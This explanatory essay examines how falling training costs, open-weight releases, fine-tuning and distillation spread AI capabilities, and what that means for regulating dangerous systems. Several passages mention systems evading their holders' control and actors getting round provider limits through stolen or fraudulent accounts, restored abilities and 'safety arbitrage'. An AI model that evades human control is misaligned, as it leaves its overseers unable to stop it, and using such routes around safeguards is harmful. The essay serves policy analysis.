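# How cheap dangerous AI is becoming, and how many actors a defense must cover

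## Why does it matter how many actors can obtain a dangerous AI system?

AI capabilities proliferate when an ability that first appears in one AI system, such as finding security holes in software, becomes available to people and organisations far from the company that built that system. This happens because producing a model of a given ability gets cheaper each year, and because some developers publish capable models for anyone to download. Proliferation is welcome for most abilities, but it is a worry for dangerous systems, meaning AI systems that could cause mass harm, either because their holders use them to cause it or because the systems act outside their holders' control.

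The number of actors (states, companies, groups or individuals able to make decisions about an AI system) directly affects what kind of protection could work. A government can send inspectors to four companies, but it has no comparable way to inspect a few hundred thousand people who each keep a copy of such a system on a hard drive.

### Making and running a language model

Most of the systems in question are language models, programs that take in text and continue it, where the text may be an essay, computer code or a command to other software. A model is mostly a long list of numbers, called weights, which the developer sets through training. During training, the model processes an enormous body of text and, at each point, predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word). The developer's computers compare the prediction with the actual next token, then adjust the weights slightly in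 the direction that would have improved the prediction. After enough rounds, the weights encode grammar, facts and a good deal of problem-solving skill.

Training an AI model requires chips, electricity, text and skilled engineers' time. Researchers measure the computing in FLOP, or single arithmetic operations. OpenAI's GPT-3, from 2020, has 175 billion weights and was trained on roughly 300 billion tokens, according to public figures. As a rule of thumb, training takes six operations per weight per token, so training GPT-3 took about 3 × 10^23 FLOP.

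Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on a much smaller set of examples. Developers use it to turn a raw text predictor into an assistant that follows instructions and refuses some requests. The same rule of thumb applies with far fewer tokens, so fine-tuning a model of GPT-3's size on 30 million tokens takes one ten-thousandth of the computation used in its original training. Anyone who has the weights can fine-tune the model for purposes the developer did not intend.

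Running a trained model, called inference, takes about two operations per weight per token. At that rate, GPT-3's entire training run used as much computation as producing about 900 billion tokens of output, more than a single user will ever need. Memory is the harder requirement because the machine must hold all the weights at once. At two bytes each, GPT-3's weights take up 350 gigabytes, which requires at least five 80-gigabyte chips. Inference costs also grow with use, so an actor who wants a thousand copies working in parallel must pay for the computation they all use.

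### Four ways to obtain a dangerous system

An actor can train one from the start, which requires every one of those inputs and is by far the most expensive route.

Building on another developer's model is cheaper than training one from scratch. An actor who has the model's weights can fine-tune it to add or restore an ability. Without the weights, the actor can still ask the model many questions and train a new model on the answers. This technique, called distillation, copies some of the original model's abilities and requires access only to its outputs.

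Actors can also download an open-weight model, meaning one whose developer has published the weights, and then they need only a machine that can run it. Heim and Pilz, in *What Increasing Compute Efficiency Means for the Proliferation of Dangerous Capabilities*, a post for the research organisation GovAI, call this kind of release irreversible. The developer cannot recall the weights or see what people do with them.

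Finally, an actor can pay for or steal an account to use a model that stays on someone else's computers. In *AI risks from non-state actors*, a collection of essays from the Brookings Institution, Chan puts the price of access to frontier models (the most capable at a given date) at several hundred dollars. The provider keeps some control because it can refuse requests, keep logs and close accounts. Chan expects malicious users to respond by seeking out the least restrictive provider, which he calls "safety arbitrage". A thief who takes the weights themselves escapes these controls, just as someone who downloaded them does.

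An actor needs only one of these routes and will tend to take the cheapest one available. The number of organisations that can afford a frontier training run is therefore only a minimum for how many actors could obtain a dangerous system, and the true number may be much higher.

### Misuse and loss of control

Deliberate misuse is the more familiar danger. Chan's examples include an AI-assisted cyberattack that disables a large bank or utility company, and step-by-step help for untrained people who want to make a biological weapon. He writes that small groups or even individuals may now be able to obtain abilities that once belonged to states and advanced militaries. Qi Haotian, replying in the same Brookings collection, stresses that AI tools for biological design become most dangerous where laboratories have weak oversight and materials cross borders easily.

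The other danger is that a system escapes its holder's control and acts in ways the holder did not intend and cannot stop. Heim and Pilz include evading human control among the dangerous capabilities that future models might show, and they expect the spread of such models to raise the chance of accidents as well as misuse. A holder can cause a disaster without wanting one, by skipping a test or trusting a flawed one.

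Even careful and well-funded people make errors of this sort. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom describes the American Castle Bravo nuclear test of 1954. The scientists calculated a yield of 6 megatons, within a range of 4 to 8, by assuming that only one of the two lithium isotopes in the bomb would react. Both reacted, and the yield was 15 megatons. The fallout poisoned the inhabitants of downwind islands and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat.

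The risk of misuse depends on how many actors with a dangerous AI system are malicious, which is presumably a small share. Loss of control depends instead on how many are careless, hurried or mistaken. That share could easily be larger, and background checks on people's intentions would not find these actors.

### The argument from falling costs

The case for concern about numbers runs as follows.

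1. The cost of obtaining an AI system of any fixed ability falls over time.
2. So the number of actors who can obtain a system with that ability rises, and this includes dangerous abilities.
3. Some of those actors will misuse the system or mishandle it.
4. A single success, or a single accident, may be catastrophic.
5. So a regime that binds only a few actors will fail to prevent catastrophe.

The first two steps concern a fixed ability. Heim and Pilz describe two effects of cheaper training. Under the access effect, a given level of performance requires less money each year, which lets in more actors. Under the performance effect, a given sum buys a better model each year, which keeps the biggest spenders in front. Both can hold at once, so a small laboratory that never catches up with the frontier may still reach, a few years late, the level at which frontier models first became dangerous.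 In their account, this happens even if the leading developers never release anything, because later actors can train equivalent models themselves.

The risk of catastrophe grows with the number of actors who hold a dangerous AI system, even if no individual actor becomes more dangerous. Suppose N actors hold such a system and each has the same small, independent chance p of causing a catastrophe with it over some period. The chance that at least one of them does so is 1 − (1 − p)^N. If p is one in a million, the chance of catastrophe is one in 100,000 with ten holders, about 1% with ten thousand, 63% with a million, and above 99.9% with ten million.

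The calculation represents regulation by its coverage, the share of dangerous attempts and dangerous mistakes that it stops. In the example with a million holders, 90% coverage lowers the risk from 63% to just under 10%. If the number of holders then grows to ten million, coverage has to reach 99% to keep the risk at that level. This is the reasoning behind the fifth step. In reality, the first holders of a new ability tend to be large companies and states, and the chance that any one of them causes a catastrophe may differ from the chance that the ten-thousandth holder does.

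### Yudkowsky's remark

An early version of the idea is a joke in Eliezer Yudkowsky's chapter *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk* (2008, drafted by 2006). He calls it Moore's Law of Mad Science, after the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles at regular intervals. As worded in Futurist Speaker's *Is Moore's Law for Mad Science Inevitable?*, the joke is that every 18 months "the minimum IQ necessary to destroy the world drops by one ..."

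Yudkowsky did not mean the numbers seriously, but he had a specific mechanism in mind. More computing power reduces the theoretical understanding a person needs to build an AI, because brute force can substitute for insight, but it does not help that person make the AI safe. *Superintelligence 27*, a reading-group guide to Bostrom's later book on machine intelligence, summarises much the same point. The mad scientist in the joke is therefore mainly someone who builds an AI he does not understand, so the remark concerns loss of control more than misuse.

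The same chapter contains an earlier version of the fourth and fifth steps. Yudkowsky sorts strategies for reducing risk by whether they need cooperation from everyone, a majority, or one concentrated group. Laws and professional norms are majority strategies. They served civilisation well before nuclear and biological weapons, when most people cooperated and the few who did not could do damage but could not ruin the whole world. He argues that a majority strategy for AI can work only if no single defector can cause a global catastrophe. In his view, whether one can depends on what kinds of AI are possible, which people can no more decide than they can decide the speed of light.

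Someone who wants to cause mass destruction needs more than intelligence. In a 2015 discussion on the computer security blog Schneier on Security, one commenter wrote that he could probably find instructions for a nuclear bomb on the internet but would have no way to get the materials.

### Bostrom's "easy nukes"

In September 1933 the physicist Leo Szilard conceived of the nuclear chain reaction. Physicists later learned that a bomb takes several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, both of which are very difficult to produce. In a thought experiment, Bostrom asks what would have followed if a piece of glass, a metal object and a battery had been enough.

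Bostrom imagines that Szilard discovers how to make a nuclear weapon from glass, metal and batteries. Szilard would want to keep this secret, but to persuade his colleagues to stop publishing, he would have to tell them why, and so spread the secret himself. Even if he convinced President Roosevelt and the United States shut down its university physics departments, some of the dismissed students would guess the reason, and foreign scientists would make the discovery independently. The government might try to control the materials instead, but they are everywhere. Bostrom expects that nihilists, extortionists and people who were merely curious would destroy many cities. His optimistic version ends with abandoned cities, no electricity, constant surveillance and execution on the spot for possessing the wrong items. In the pessimistic one, factions fight civil wars with nuclear weapons. In reality,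 nine states have the bomb and no private group is known to have had one. Bostrom attributes this to luck, because nuclear weapons happened to be hard to make.

Bostrom generalises this into the hypothesis that, if technological development continues, some set of capabilities will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves what he calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". He defines this condition by three features. States cannot reliably stop individuals and small groups from doing things that nearly everyone opposes. The world has no reliable way to solve global coordination problems. And people's motives vary so widely that some people, the "apocalyptic residual", would act to destroy civilisation even at great personal sacrifice. He defines devastation as the death of at least 15% of the world's population, or a fall of more than half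 in global economic output that lasts over a decade. He leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, but thinks it unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

Nick Bostrom's "The Vulnerable World Hypothesis" uses easy-to-make nuclear weapons as its model for a "Type-1" vulnerability. This is a technology so destructive and so easy to use that the few people willing to cause mass destruction, even at great cost to themselves, make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely. The more destructive a technology is, the harder it can be to use and still pose this threat. If five semi-skilled people needed a year to make one bulky bomb of a few kilotons, most cities would probably survive. If the same team could spend that year making a pathogen that kills billions from a single release, Bostrom thinks civilisation would probably fall within a few years.

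This argument depends on there being a residual of people who cannot be deterred. Bostrom argues that human character varies so much that, for any action, however immoral or self-defeating, some fraction of people would take it out of hatred, delusion, revenge, greed or curiosity. Even a tiny fraction of a large population is many people, and he finds it plausible that more than one person in a million cannot be deterred. In an essay with Matthew van der Merwe, quoted in Mind Matters (2021), he concludes more strongly that the ruin of civilisation is "virtually certain" once a means of mass killing becomes easy enough to use.

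Bostrom also doubts that shrinking the residual would help much. He estimates that halving it might cut Type-1 risk by only 5 or 10%. Nobody knows in advance whether a new technology will let one person kill a million people, a billion or everyone, so the number of attackers needed for devastation is uncertain by several orders of magnitude. Halving the number of attackers is a change of about 0.3 orders of magnitude, so if the uncertainty is spread evenly over four, halving changes the outcome in roughly 7.5% of cases. Bostrom infers that general protection would require extremely effective preventive policing and strong global governance.

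### Which premises are empirical

Researchers can directly measure whether costs fall. Heim and Pilz cite image classifiers that reach 93% accuracy on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. Training one cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. It is harder to measure how many more actors can afford to train a system as a result. In their simple model, Heim and Pilz assume that all actors have the same access to better chips and methods and that each actor's spending stays constant, but they note that either assumption may be false.

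Bostrom argues from a general view of human nature that some holders would misuse or mishandle a dangerous system. This is an empirical claim about rare events, so a count of cases would be better support. Whether a single successful misuse could be catastrophic depends on the technology and on the defences in place at the time. The evidence on that question has to be indirect, since no one has seen such a catastrophe happen.

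The fifth step is an inference that also relies on the factual assumption that rules for a few developers don't affect everyone else's access. The models that everyone else copies, downloads or rents may come from those same developers, in which case the rules could affect many more actors. Using the word "fail" also involves a judgment about how much risk is tolerable. Stopping 99 out of 100 attempts would be a good record against credit-card fraud, but a terrible one if each attempt involved a pathogen that could kill billions.

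## How fast does the cost of training a model of fixed ability fall?

The cost of the computing in a training run depends on how many arithmetic operations the run needs and how many operations a dollar buys. Both tend to change in the buyer's favour. If a model cost C0 to train when it first appeared, then training another model of the same ability t years later costs

C(t) = C0 / (h × a)^t

where h is the factor by which computing per dollar grows each year, and a is the factor by which the computing needed for that ability shrinks each year. With h at 1.5 and a at 3, the cost falls 4.5-fold in one year and about 20-fold in two.

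The formula assumes that h and a are constant over time and the same for every buyer and every ability, and it leaves out salaries and data. Researchers know h fairly well, but their central estimates of a vary from about 3 to about 20. Depending on which estimate is used, a follower with a small budget needs one year or several to match a frontier model.

### What a dollar of computing buys

Epoch AI, a research organisation that collects data on AI trends, measured h from chip sales. For each quarter from 2023 to 2025, it divided the combined performance of the AI chips sold by the money spent on them. Performance per dollar grew by about 49% a year after adjusting for inflation (90% confidence interval: 36% to 66%), so h is about 1.49. Without the adjustment, growth was 45%. The performance measure multiplies a chip's operations per second by the number of bits in each number it handles,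 so switching to shorter, less precise numbers does not count as progress.

Comparing two chips over a longer period again shows performance per dollar growing by close to 49% a year. In 2025 dollars, Nvidia's GB300 costs about 5.5 times the 2016 launch price of its P100 and has roughly 200 times the performance, so performance per dollar rose about 37-fold in nine years. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026) found that the speed of these chips at 16-bit arithmetic doubled every 1.43 years while release prices doubled about every five years, which implies that speed per dollar grew about 41% a year.

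An h between 1.4 and 1.5 therefore looks reasonable as an average, but growth in a single year can be far from it. In Epoch AI's data, performance per dollar grew only 6% a year from 2023 to mid-2024. It then roughly doubled each year as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell generation of chips.

These figures also describe peak performance on a specification sheet. A training run spends part of its time moving numbers between memory and processor, and Del Sozzo and colleagues found that memory size and bandwidth doubled only every 3.3 to 3.4 years. A run limited by memory therefore gains less from each new generation of hardware than the peak figures suggest.

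Small buyers may do worse than the average too. Epoch AI prices Google's and Amazon's own chips at roughly what those companies pay their manufacturing partners, but an outside customer would probably pay more. Someone who kept buying Nvidia's H100 got only about 25% more performance per inflation-adjusted dollar in late 2025 than in early 2023. A buyer's location also matters, because US export rules restrict the sale of some chips to certain countries. Del Sozzo and colleagues put the performance gap between restricted and allowed chips at 23.6-fold, and estimate that recent policy proposals could shrink it to about 3.5-fold.

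### Inferring a from old models

Researchers have to use existing models to infer how fast the cost of training a model of fixed ability falls. For each one, they need to know when it came out, how much computing went into training it and how capable it is.

Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, measured capability by how well a model predicts text. The usual score is the loss, which is high when the model gives a low probability to the token that actually comes next. Earlier work had found that loss falls in a regular way as the number of weights N and the number of training tokens D increase:

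L = E + A / N^α + B / D^β

E is the loss that remains however large the model and its training text become, and A, B, α and β are constants that researchers fit to data. Ho and colleagues added time to this equation by assuming that each year of progress multiplies the effective sizes of N and D by fixed factors, so that a model from 2020 behaves like a larger model from 2015. They fitted these factors to about 231 models from 2012 to 2023, using the models' scores on Wikipedia articles and an older collection of English text.

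They found that the computing needed to reach a given loss halved about every eight months, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 5 to 14 months. The yearly factor, a, is therefore about 2.8, with a range of 1.8 to 5.3, and people usually round the central figure to 3. The estimate covers only pre-training and excludes later improvements, such as those from fine-tuning.

In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) at Epoch AI and Google DeepMind instead used benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions. Most benchmarks stop being useful within a few years because the best models answer nearly everything correctly, so the researchers combined 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. They assumed that a model's score depends on the gap between its ability and the benchmark's difficulty, and estimated all the abilities and difficulties together.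 This puts models on one scale even if they were never tested on the same benchmark.

They then related ability C to training computation F:

C = k × log F + b

In this equation, k is how much ability a developer gains from more computing, and b is the quality of the methods and data. Estimating k requires models that differ in size but share a training recipe. Only three families, all versions of Meta's LLaMA, had enough data, and their average k was 0.168. Among frontier models, excluding known cases of distillation, b rose by 0.297 a year. The computing needed for a fixed ability therefore fell by a factor of exp(0.297/0.168), or about 6, each year.

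This estimate depends heavily on twelve LLaMA models. Because k is in an exponent, a small change in it has a large effect on a. For the same yearly rise in b, a is about 4.4 with the k from LLaMA 2 (0.20) and about 12 with the k from LLaMA 3.1 (0.12). Across the three families, and allowing for statistical error, Ho and colleagues give a range from 1 (no progress) to 50.

A simpler method avoids the equations. A researcher picks a level of ability, finds the models that reached it with less computing than any before them, and draws a line through those points. An essay on software progress in Epoch AI's newsletter lists a 2025 estimate by Scher, who used this method and found that the computing needed fell by a median factor of 16 a year. Scher's overall guess was a factor of 20, with an 80% range of 2 to 200. When the Rosetta Stone team tried the method as a check, they got factors from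 2 to 400 a year depending on the level of ability, with a median of about 10.

Each line passes through only a few models, so one odd pair can distort it badly. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4 and performed similarly with about a fifth of the training computation. If that fivefold drop repeated every month, the computation needed would fall by a factor of 5^12, or about 244 million, in a year. More likely, the two companies' methods differed in efficiency all along.

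The Epoch AI essay, whose author contributed to some of these estimates, gives a best guess of a tenfold fall per year once all training is included, with an 80% range of 2-fold to 50-fold. The author notes that this guess might be different on another day.

### Why the estimates disagree

The 2024 estimate measures progress at predicting text, while the later ones measure progress at answering test questions. A developer can train specifically for popular tests, which would make progress look faster than it is. The Rosetta Stone paper checked for this by comparing benchmarks on which leading developers publish their results with benchmarks they ignore. Models scored 0.12 units higher on the first group, on a scale where the best models gain about 0.55 a year, and the difference was not statistically significant. Training for popular tests therefore probably explains little of the gap between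 the estimates of 3 and 16.

The difference between leading and following explains more. A company at the frontier has to find out what works, whereas a follower can read the published methods and, in some cases, train on the leader's outputs. Scher's method picks out the most efficient model at each level, so it counts these advantages. It also starts each line with the first model to reach a level, whose developer may have used more computing than it needed in order to get there first. The follower's rate is the relevant one for estimating how many actors can obtain a dangerous system, because a follower saves the same money whether the saving came from invention or copying. That rate may not apply when the leader keeps both its methods and its outputs private.

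Distillation makes training costs look lower than they are, because researchers normally count only the computing used to train the copy and leave out what the original model cost. Developers rarely say how much they use it. When Ho and colleagues put known distilled models back into their 2025 data, their estimate moved only from 6 to 5, so the effect within that dataset was small. But they warn that some of the models they counted as ordinary may have been partly distilled.

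A more serious statistical problem with the 2024 estimate is that its equation assumes all developers have equally good methods at any given moment, which is plainly false. If the developers with the best methods also run the largest training runs, the fit can easily attribute to the passage of time a gain that came from larger training runs, or the reverse. Parker Whitfill, a researcher who examined the estimate, argued that correcting for this could make the estimated rate of progress up to nine times slower. The Epoch AI essay acknowledges that this objection is potentially devastating.

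### Gains that appear only at large scale

All of these estimates assume that a better method saves the same proportion of computing in a small run as in a large one. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues tested this assumption in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) by training small models. They started with the 2024 estimate, which implies that methods became about 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023, and tried to identify the inventions responsible.

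The researchers first took a modern model and swapped out its improvements one at a time, retraining it after each swap to see how much more computing it needed to reach the same ability. Most changes made less than a twofold difference. Together, the improvements they tested gave a 7.9-fold gain over the older design. Multiplying the separate gains gives 21.7, so the improvements partly overlap. The total stayed below 100-fold even after they added generous estimates from other research for data and for changes they could not test.

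They then varied the size of the runs, comparing the LSTM, a type of network that was standard before 2017, with the transformer, which nearly all language models now use. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much computing as the transformer to reach a modest level of performance, and 29 times as much to reach a better one. The transformer's advantage grew with the size of the run. When Gundlach and colleagues extended the trend to the training runs of 2023, they found a total efficiency gain of about 3,360 times since 2012, or 2.1 times a year.

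Two changes together accounted for 88% of that gain on a logarithmic scale. They were the switch to the transformer and Chinchilla scaling, which is a better division of computing between a larger model and more training text. But in runs of only 10^16 FLOP, all the progress since 2012 might amount to a factor of 20, less than the 32-fold improvement in hardware that Moore's law would give over ten years.

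Gundlach and colleagues conclude that better methods have helped large developers much more than small ones. This is true of the models each can train on its own budget. But the finding is less reassuring about the spread of frontier abilities, because methods that work best at large scale cut costs most for abilities that first took a very large training run.

The result matters more for predictions, because each developer can switch from LSTMs to transformers only once, and today's frontier models are already transformers. Someone trying to match one of them next year gets no further saving from the switch. Gundlach and colleagues illustrate this with mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of their weights for each token. A series of ever-larger models of this kind seems to become 63% more efficient every year when compared with LSTMs, but has a constant twofold advantage over ordinary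 transformers. A high past value of a is therefore weak evidence that a will be high from now on.

The strength of this evidence is open to dispute. The LSTM runs used less than 10^17 FLOP, but the conclusions concern runs about 100,000 times larger. The team did not test the effect of training data, and it notes that better settings for the LSTM might narrow the gap. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) goes further, saying it has been conclusively shown that progress so far has mostly favoured large runs. Its appendix considers an extreme version in which better methods add nothing until a developer has enough computing power to use them. "Conclusively" is too strong for evidence extrapolated this far, though the direction of the effect seems likely to be right.

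Better training data is the main rival explanation. The Epoch AI essay compares GPT-2 with DeepSeek-V3, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released almost six years later. If efficiency improved 10 times a year, DeepSeek-V3's methods should be about a million times more efficient than GPT-2's, yet the two designs are not very different. According to the essay, Beren Millidge makes the best argument that data accounts for most of the difference. Developers used to train on raw web pages, but now they filter the text heavily, mix it carefully and generate more of it with other models.

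The two explanations have different implications for small developers. If the gains come from data, a small developer can use them as soon as somebody publishes the data, but if they come from scale, it has to wait until it can afford a larger run. The essay's author thinks both matter but notes that capabilities improved over the past year without much growth in training computation, which is easier to explain by better data than by scale.

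### From $100 million to $1 million

Suppose a frontier model cost $100 million to train. The time until a model of equal ability costs $1 million is log(100) / log(h × a). The table uses the measured h of 1.49 and also gives the time until the cost reaches $10,000, which many individuals could pay.

| Yearly gain a | Where the value comes from | Years to $1 million | Years to $10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
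| 2 | Low end of the range in Epoch AI's essay | 4.2 | 8.4 |
| 3 | Ho and colleagues, 2024 | 3.1 | 6.2 |
| 6 | Ho and colleagues, 2025 | 2.1 | 4.2 |
| 10 | Best guess in Epoch AI's essay | 1.7 | 3.4 |
| 16 | Scher's median | 1.5 | 2.9 |
| 60 | A very fast case | 1.0 | 2.0 |

The last row is plausible as a statistical bound. When the Epoch AI essay recalculated the 2024 estimate with newer data, the central value stayed at 3, but the 95% interval widened to between 1.5 and 64.

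Errors in h matter far less. With a at 3, using the 41% growth rate implied by Del Sozzo and colleagues' figures instead of 49% delays the $1 million mark by little more than a month. Even if hardware improved at only 6% a year, as it did for a while in 2023 and 2024, the wait would be 4.0 years instead of 3.1. Export controls and chip shortages can still stop a particular actor from buying chips, but they have little effect on how quickly the required computation shrinks.

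The table's right-hand column is less certain than the middle one because it assumes that the same rate continues through a 10,000-fold fall in cost, which takes six to eight years in the slower rows. If most of the past gain came from a few design changes that can't be repeated, the early part of that fall could happen on schedule and the rest could take much longer.

### What actual training runs cost

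Estimating a by matching an old model's performance with newer methods requires less statistical analysis. The best-known case involves AlexNet, the leading image classifier of 2012. Hernandez and Brown, whose work Ho and colleagues describe in the 2024 paper, reimplemented newer published models and found that by 2019 a developer could match AlexNet with 44 times less computing, which puts a at about 1.7. Heim and Pilz cite ImageNet training costs that fell by a factor of about 3.8 a year through cheaper chips and better methods combined. If h was 1.4, a was roughly 2.7.

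For language models, the Epoch AI essay compares GPT-3 with gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight model that OpenAI released in 2025. Both used about the same amount of training computation, but gpt-oss-20b scores far higher on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects. The essay uses the scores of earlier GPT models trained with different amounts of computation to work out how much extra computation the same improvement would once have taken. That amount corresponds to an a of 2 to 5.

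These three cases all fall at the lower end of the table. Because there are so few, and two concern image classifiers, they cannot rule out a rate of 10 or 16 for recent language models, but they make it hard to treat the highest estimates as typical.

The most frequently quoted figure is the training cost of about $5.6 million that DeepSeek reported for DeepSeek-V3, which sounded startlingly low for a model of its ability. Under the formula, the cost falls from $100 million to $5.6 million in 1.9 years if a is 3, 1.3 years if a is 6, and 0.9 years if a is 16. One would therefore expect a cost this low from a competent follower a year or two behind, and the figure alone does little to show which value of a is right.

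The $5.6 million also covers only the final training run. It excludes staff, data, earlier smaller experiments and failed runs. The experiments and failed runs can cost a lot, because many improvements that work in small models stop working in large ones, and a developer finds out only by paying for a larger test. According to the Epoch AI essay, OpenAI and Anthropic each spend billions of dollars on data-related costs, including environments for reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and training rewards its successes. Counting only the final pre-training run also leaves out the cost of computing for that practice and of running other models to produce training text.

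These omissions matter most for the first developer to reach an ability, which has to pay all of these costs. A later developer can skip many of the failed experiments if someone has published a working recipe, and can save on data if someone has published that too. The price of the final run is then a fair approximation of its computing bill. The later developer still needs people who can keep thousands of chips working together for weeks, and cheaper computing does not directly reduce what they charge.

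### Extending the trend to the models of 2026

Developers of the leading models rarely disclose how much computing they use, so outsiders can only estimate it. This uncertainty does not affect the time the formula gives for a hundredfold fall in cost, which is the same for a $100 million model as for a $1 billion one. But if the true starting price is ten times the assumed one, the cost reaches a given level later than estimated, by about 1.5 years if a is 3, one year if a is 6 and nine months if a is 16.

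The missing numbers weaken estimates of a itself more. A researcher who does not know what the best models used cannot say how much less a follower needed. Public data is especially scarce for post-training, which includes fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. The Epoch AI essay found too little to work out a trend. The only yearly rate it lists is Anthropic's figure of 3, which Anthropic calls informal and does not explain.

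Reasoning models, which produce long chains of intermediate steps before they answer, also complicate the definition. In a 2025 analysis that the essay cites, Ho and Berg estimated that early reasoning models improved on some science and mathematics tests by as much as they would have with ten times the training computation. Part of that gain comes from extra computation every time someone uses the model. A follower could therefore match a frontier model's test scores with a cheaper training run by paying more for each answer. *The Price of Progress* (2025) finds that the price of running a model at a given level of benchmark performance falls by a factor of 5 to 10 each year.

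The historical rate may also have depended on the steady growth of training runs. Gundlach and colleagues note that if the largest savings appear only in large runs, a shortage of chips or electricity would slow progress in methods as well as growth in size. But frontier abilities have recently kept rising while training computation grew little. For 2026 models, a yearly gain of several times is a fair working assumption, and the essay's 10 is reasonable for a planner who needs a single number. Planners should also prepare for a = 2, where a $100 million model takes more than four years to become a $1 million one, and for a = 50, where it takes about thirteen months.

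## How much cheaper is it to build on someone else's model?

An actor who trains a model from scratch pays to teach it grammar, facts, programming and much else before it reaches the ability the actor wants. A downloaded model has already learned these, so an actor who starts with one pays only to add that ability.

As a rule of thumb, training takes six floating-point operations (FLOP) per weight per token. Alibaba trained its Qwen2.5 models of 2024 on up to 18 trillion tokens, which comes to about 3.5 × 10^24 FLOP for the version with 32 billion weights. An Nvidia H100 chip that sustains 4 × 10^14 FLOP a second would need 2.4 million hours, costing roughly $5 million to $7 million at a rental price of $2 to $3 an hour. Training the finished model further on 4 billion tokens would take about 530 hours on the same chip and cost $1,100 to $1,600.

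### Fine-tuning

Fine-tuning on worked examples requires the weights, the examples and a few rented chips. In January 2025 NovaSky, a group at the University of California, Berkeley, turned the 32-billion-weight Qwen2.5 into a reasoning model called Sky-T1. The group trained it on 17,000 examples using eight H100s for 19 hours, and put the cost at $450. Weeks later a Stanford-led team made a similar model, s1, from the same Qwen model with only 1,000 examples. Training took 26 minutes on 16 H100s, or about seven chip-hours, which would cost $14 to $21 at rental prices of $2 to $3 per chip-hour.

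On AIME, a hard American school mathematics competition, s1 scored 50%, against 27% for the Qwen model it was built from. It reached 57% when the researchers made it reason for longer. The test has only 30 questions, so the first gain is seven more correct answers. Even so, 1,000 examples are too few to teach a model much mathematics. The s1 team thinks Qwen had already learned most of the necessary skill in its original training, and that the examples mainly taught it to work through a problem at length. Fine-tuning of this kind is good at changing how a model works and sharpening a narrow skill, but much worse at supplying broad knowledge that the original model lacks.

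The prices leave out salaries, failed attempts and the base model, which Alibaba had already paid for. The worked solutions came from stronger reasoning models, Alibaba's QwQ for Sky-T1 and Google's Gemini for s1, and the s1 team collected about 59,000 questions before choosing its 1,000. The $20 pays only for repeating a method that someone else has already worked out.

Both projects also used a fairly small model. Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion weights according to ASCII.jp's *中国AI「Kimi K3」、Fableを蒸留？* (2026). That is nearly 90 times as many as the Qwen model has. At two bytes each, the weights fill 5.6 terabytes, so holding them takes seventy 80-gigabyte chips. Ordinary fine-tuning needs several times more memory, although methods that train only a small set of added weights avoid most of the extra. Adapting the largest open-weight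 models of 2026 therefore requires a rented cluster, and the $20 figure does not apply to them.

### Reinforcement learning on a downloaded model

Reinforcement learning rewards a model's successes at practice tasks. It doesn't require a stronger model to copy from, so the result isn't limited by that model's ability. It does require a base model that sometimes succeeds, many tasks with checkable answers, and engineers who can run the process. Computing also costs more than it does with copying, because the model has to generate many long attempts for each small improvement.

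DeepSeek published the best-known cost for this step. In material accompanying its September 2025 *Nature* paper on the reasoning model R1, the company reported that training R1 from its base model, DeepSeek-V3, took 147,000 hours on Nvidia H800 chips, or $294,000 at $2 an hour. That is about 5% of the $5.6 million it had reported for V3's final training run. The $294,000 excludes V3 itself, staff, and earlier experiments on a smaller model. V3's weights are public, so another actor could have skipped the $5.6 million, but would have had to build the tasks and the training software.

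Most individuals cannot afford a few hundred thousand dollars, but a university department or a small company easily can. When OpenAI's researchers modelled a capable attacker in 2025, they assumed a seven-figure computing budget for this kind of work.

### Distillation

Sky-T1 and s1 were also small cases of distillation, since their training examples came from other models. Distillation on a larger scale requires either the teacher model's weights or enough access to collect its answers in bulk.

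Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) notes that about 4 billion tokens are enough to distil R1 into a smaller model. The training then costs $1,100 to $1,600, as described above. If R1's answers cost $2 per million tokens, buying them adds $8,000, which is more than the cost of training.

The gap between the cost of buying a model's output and the cost of training on it is probably wider at 2026 scale. The essay estimates that MiniMax, a Chinese developer, may have obtained 100 billion tokens from Anthropic's Claude models. At an assumed $10 per million tokens, that output costs $1 million, while training a 32-billion-weight model on it costs $27,000 to $40,000. A buyer using cheap subscriptions or resellers might pay much less for the output.

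Epoch AI concludes that distillation can probably reduce the computing needed to build a broadly capable model several-fold, but doubts that the reduction reaches tenfold. It acknowledges that its evidence is patchy. Olmo 3, an open model whose training included distillation, beat the best open models of its size with a sixth of the tokens. Other parts of the training process also contributed, so distillation accounts for at most a sixfold reduction. OpenAI's "mini" models seem to have several times fewer weights than the models they came from, and human voters preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5-mini only about 56% of the time. The saving can be far larger for a developer that wants only a narrow ability.

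If methods improve threefold a year and computing per dollar grows by 49%, the cost of a given ability falls about 4.5-fold a year. At that rate, a one-off saving of three to five times would bring forward the dates in the previous section by about nine to thirteen months. Adding this saving to the fastest estimates, such as Scher's, would count part of it twice, because they already include some of what followers gain by copying.

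### The allegations of 2026

Computer Weekly's *US artificial intelligence developers accuse Chinese firms of stealing their data* describes a letter that OpenAI sent to Congress on 12 February 2026. In it, OpenAI accused DeepSeek of free-riding on American developers and said that Chinese companies used resellers to get around its access limits. On 23 February, Anthropic, which does not sell Claude in China, alleged in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) that three Chinese developers had held more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed over 13 million of the exchanges to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and only about 150,000 to DeepSeek.

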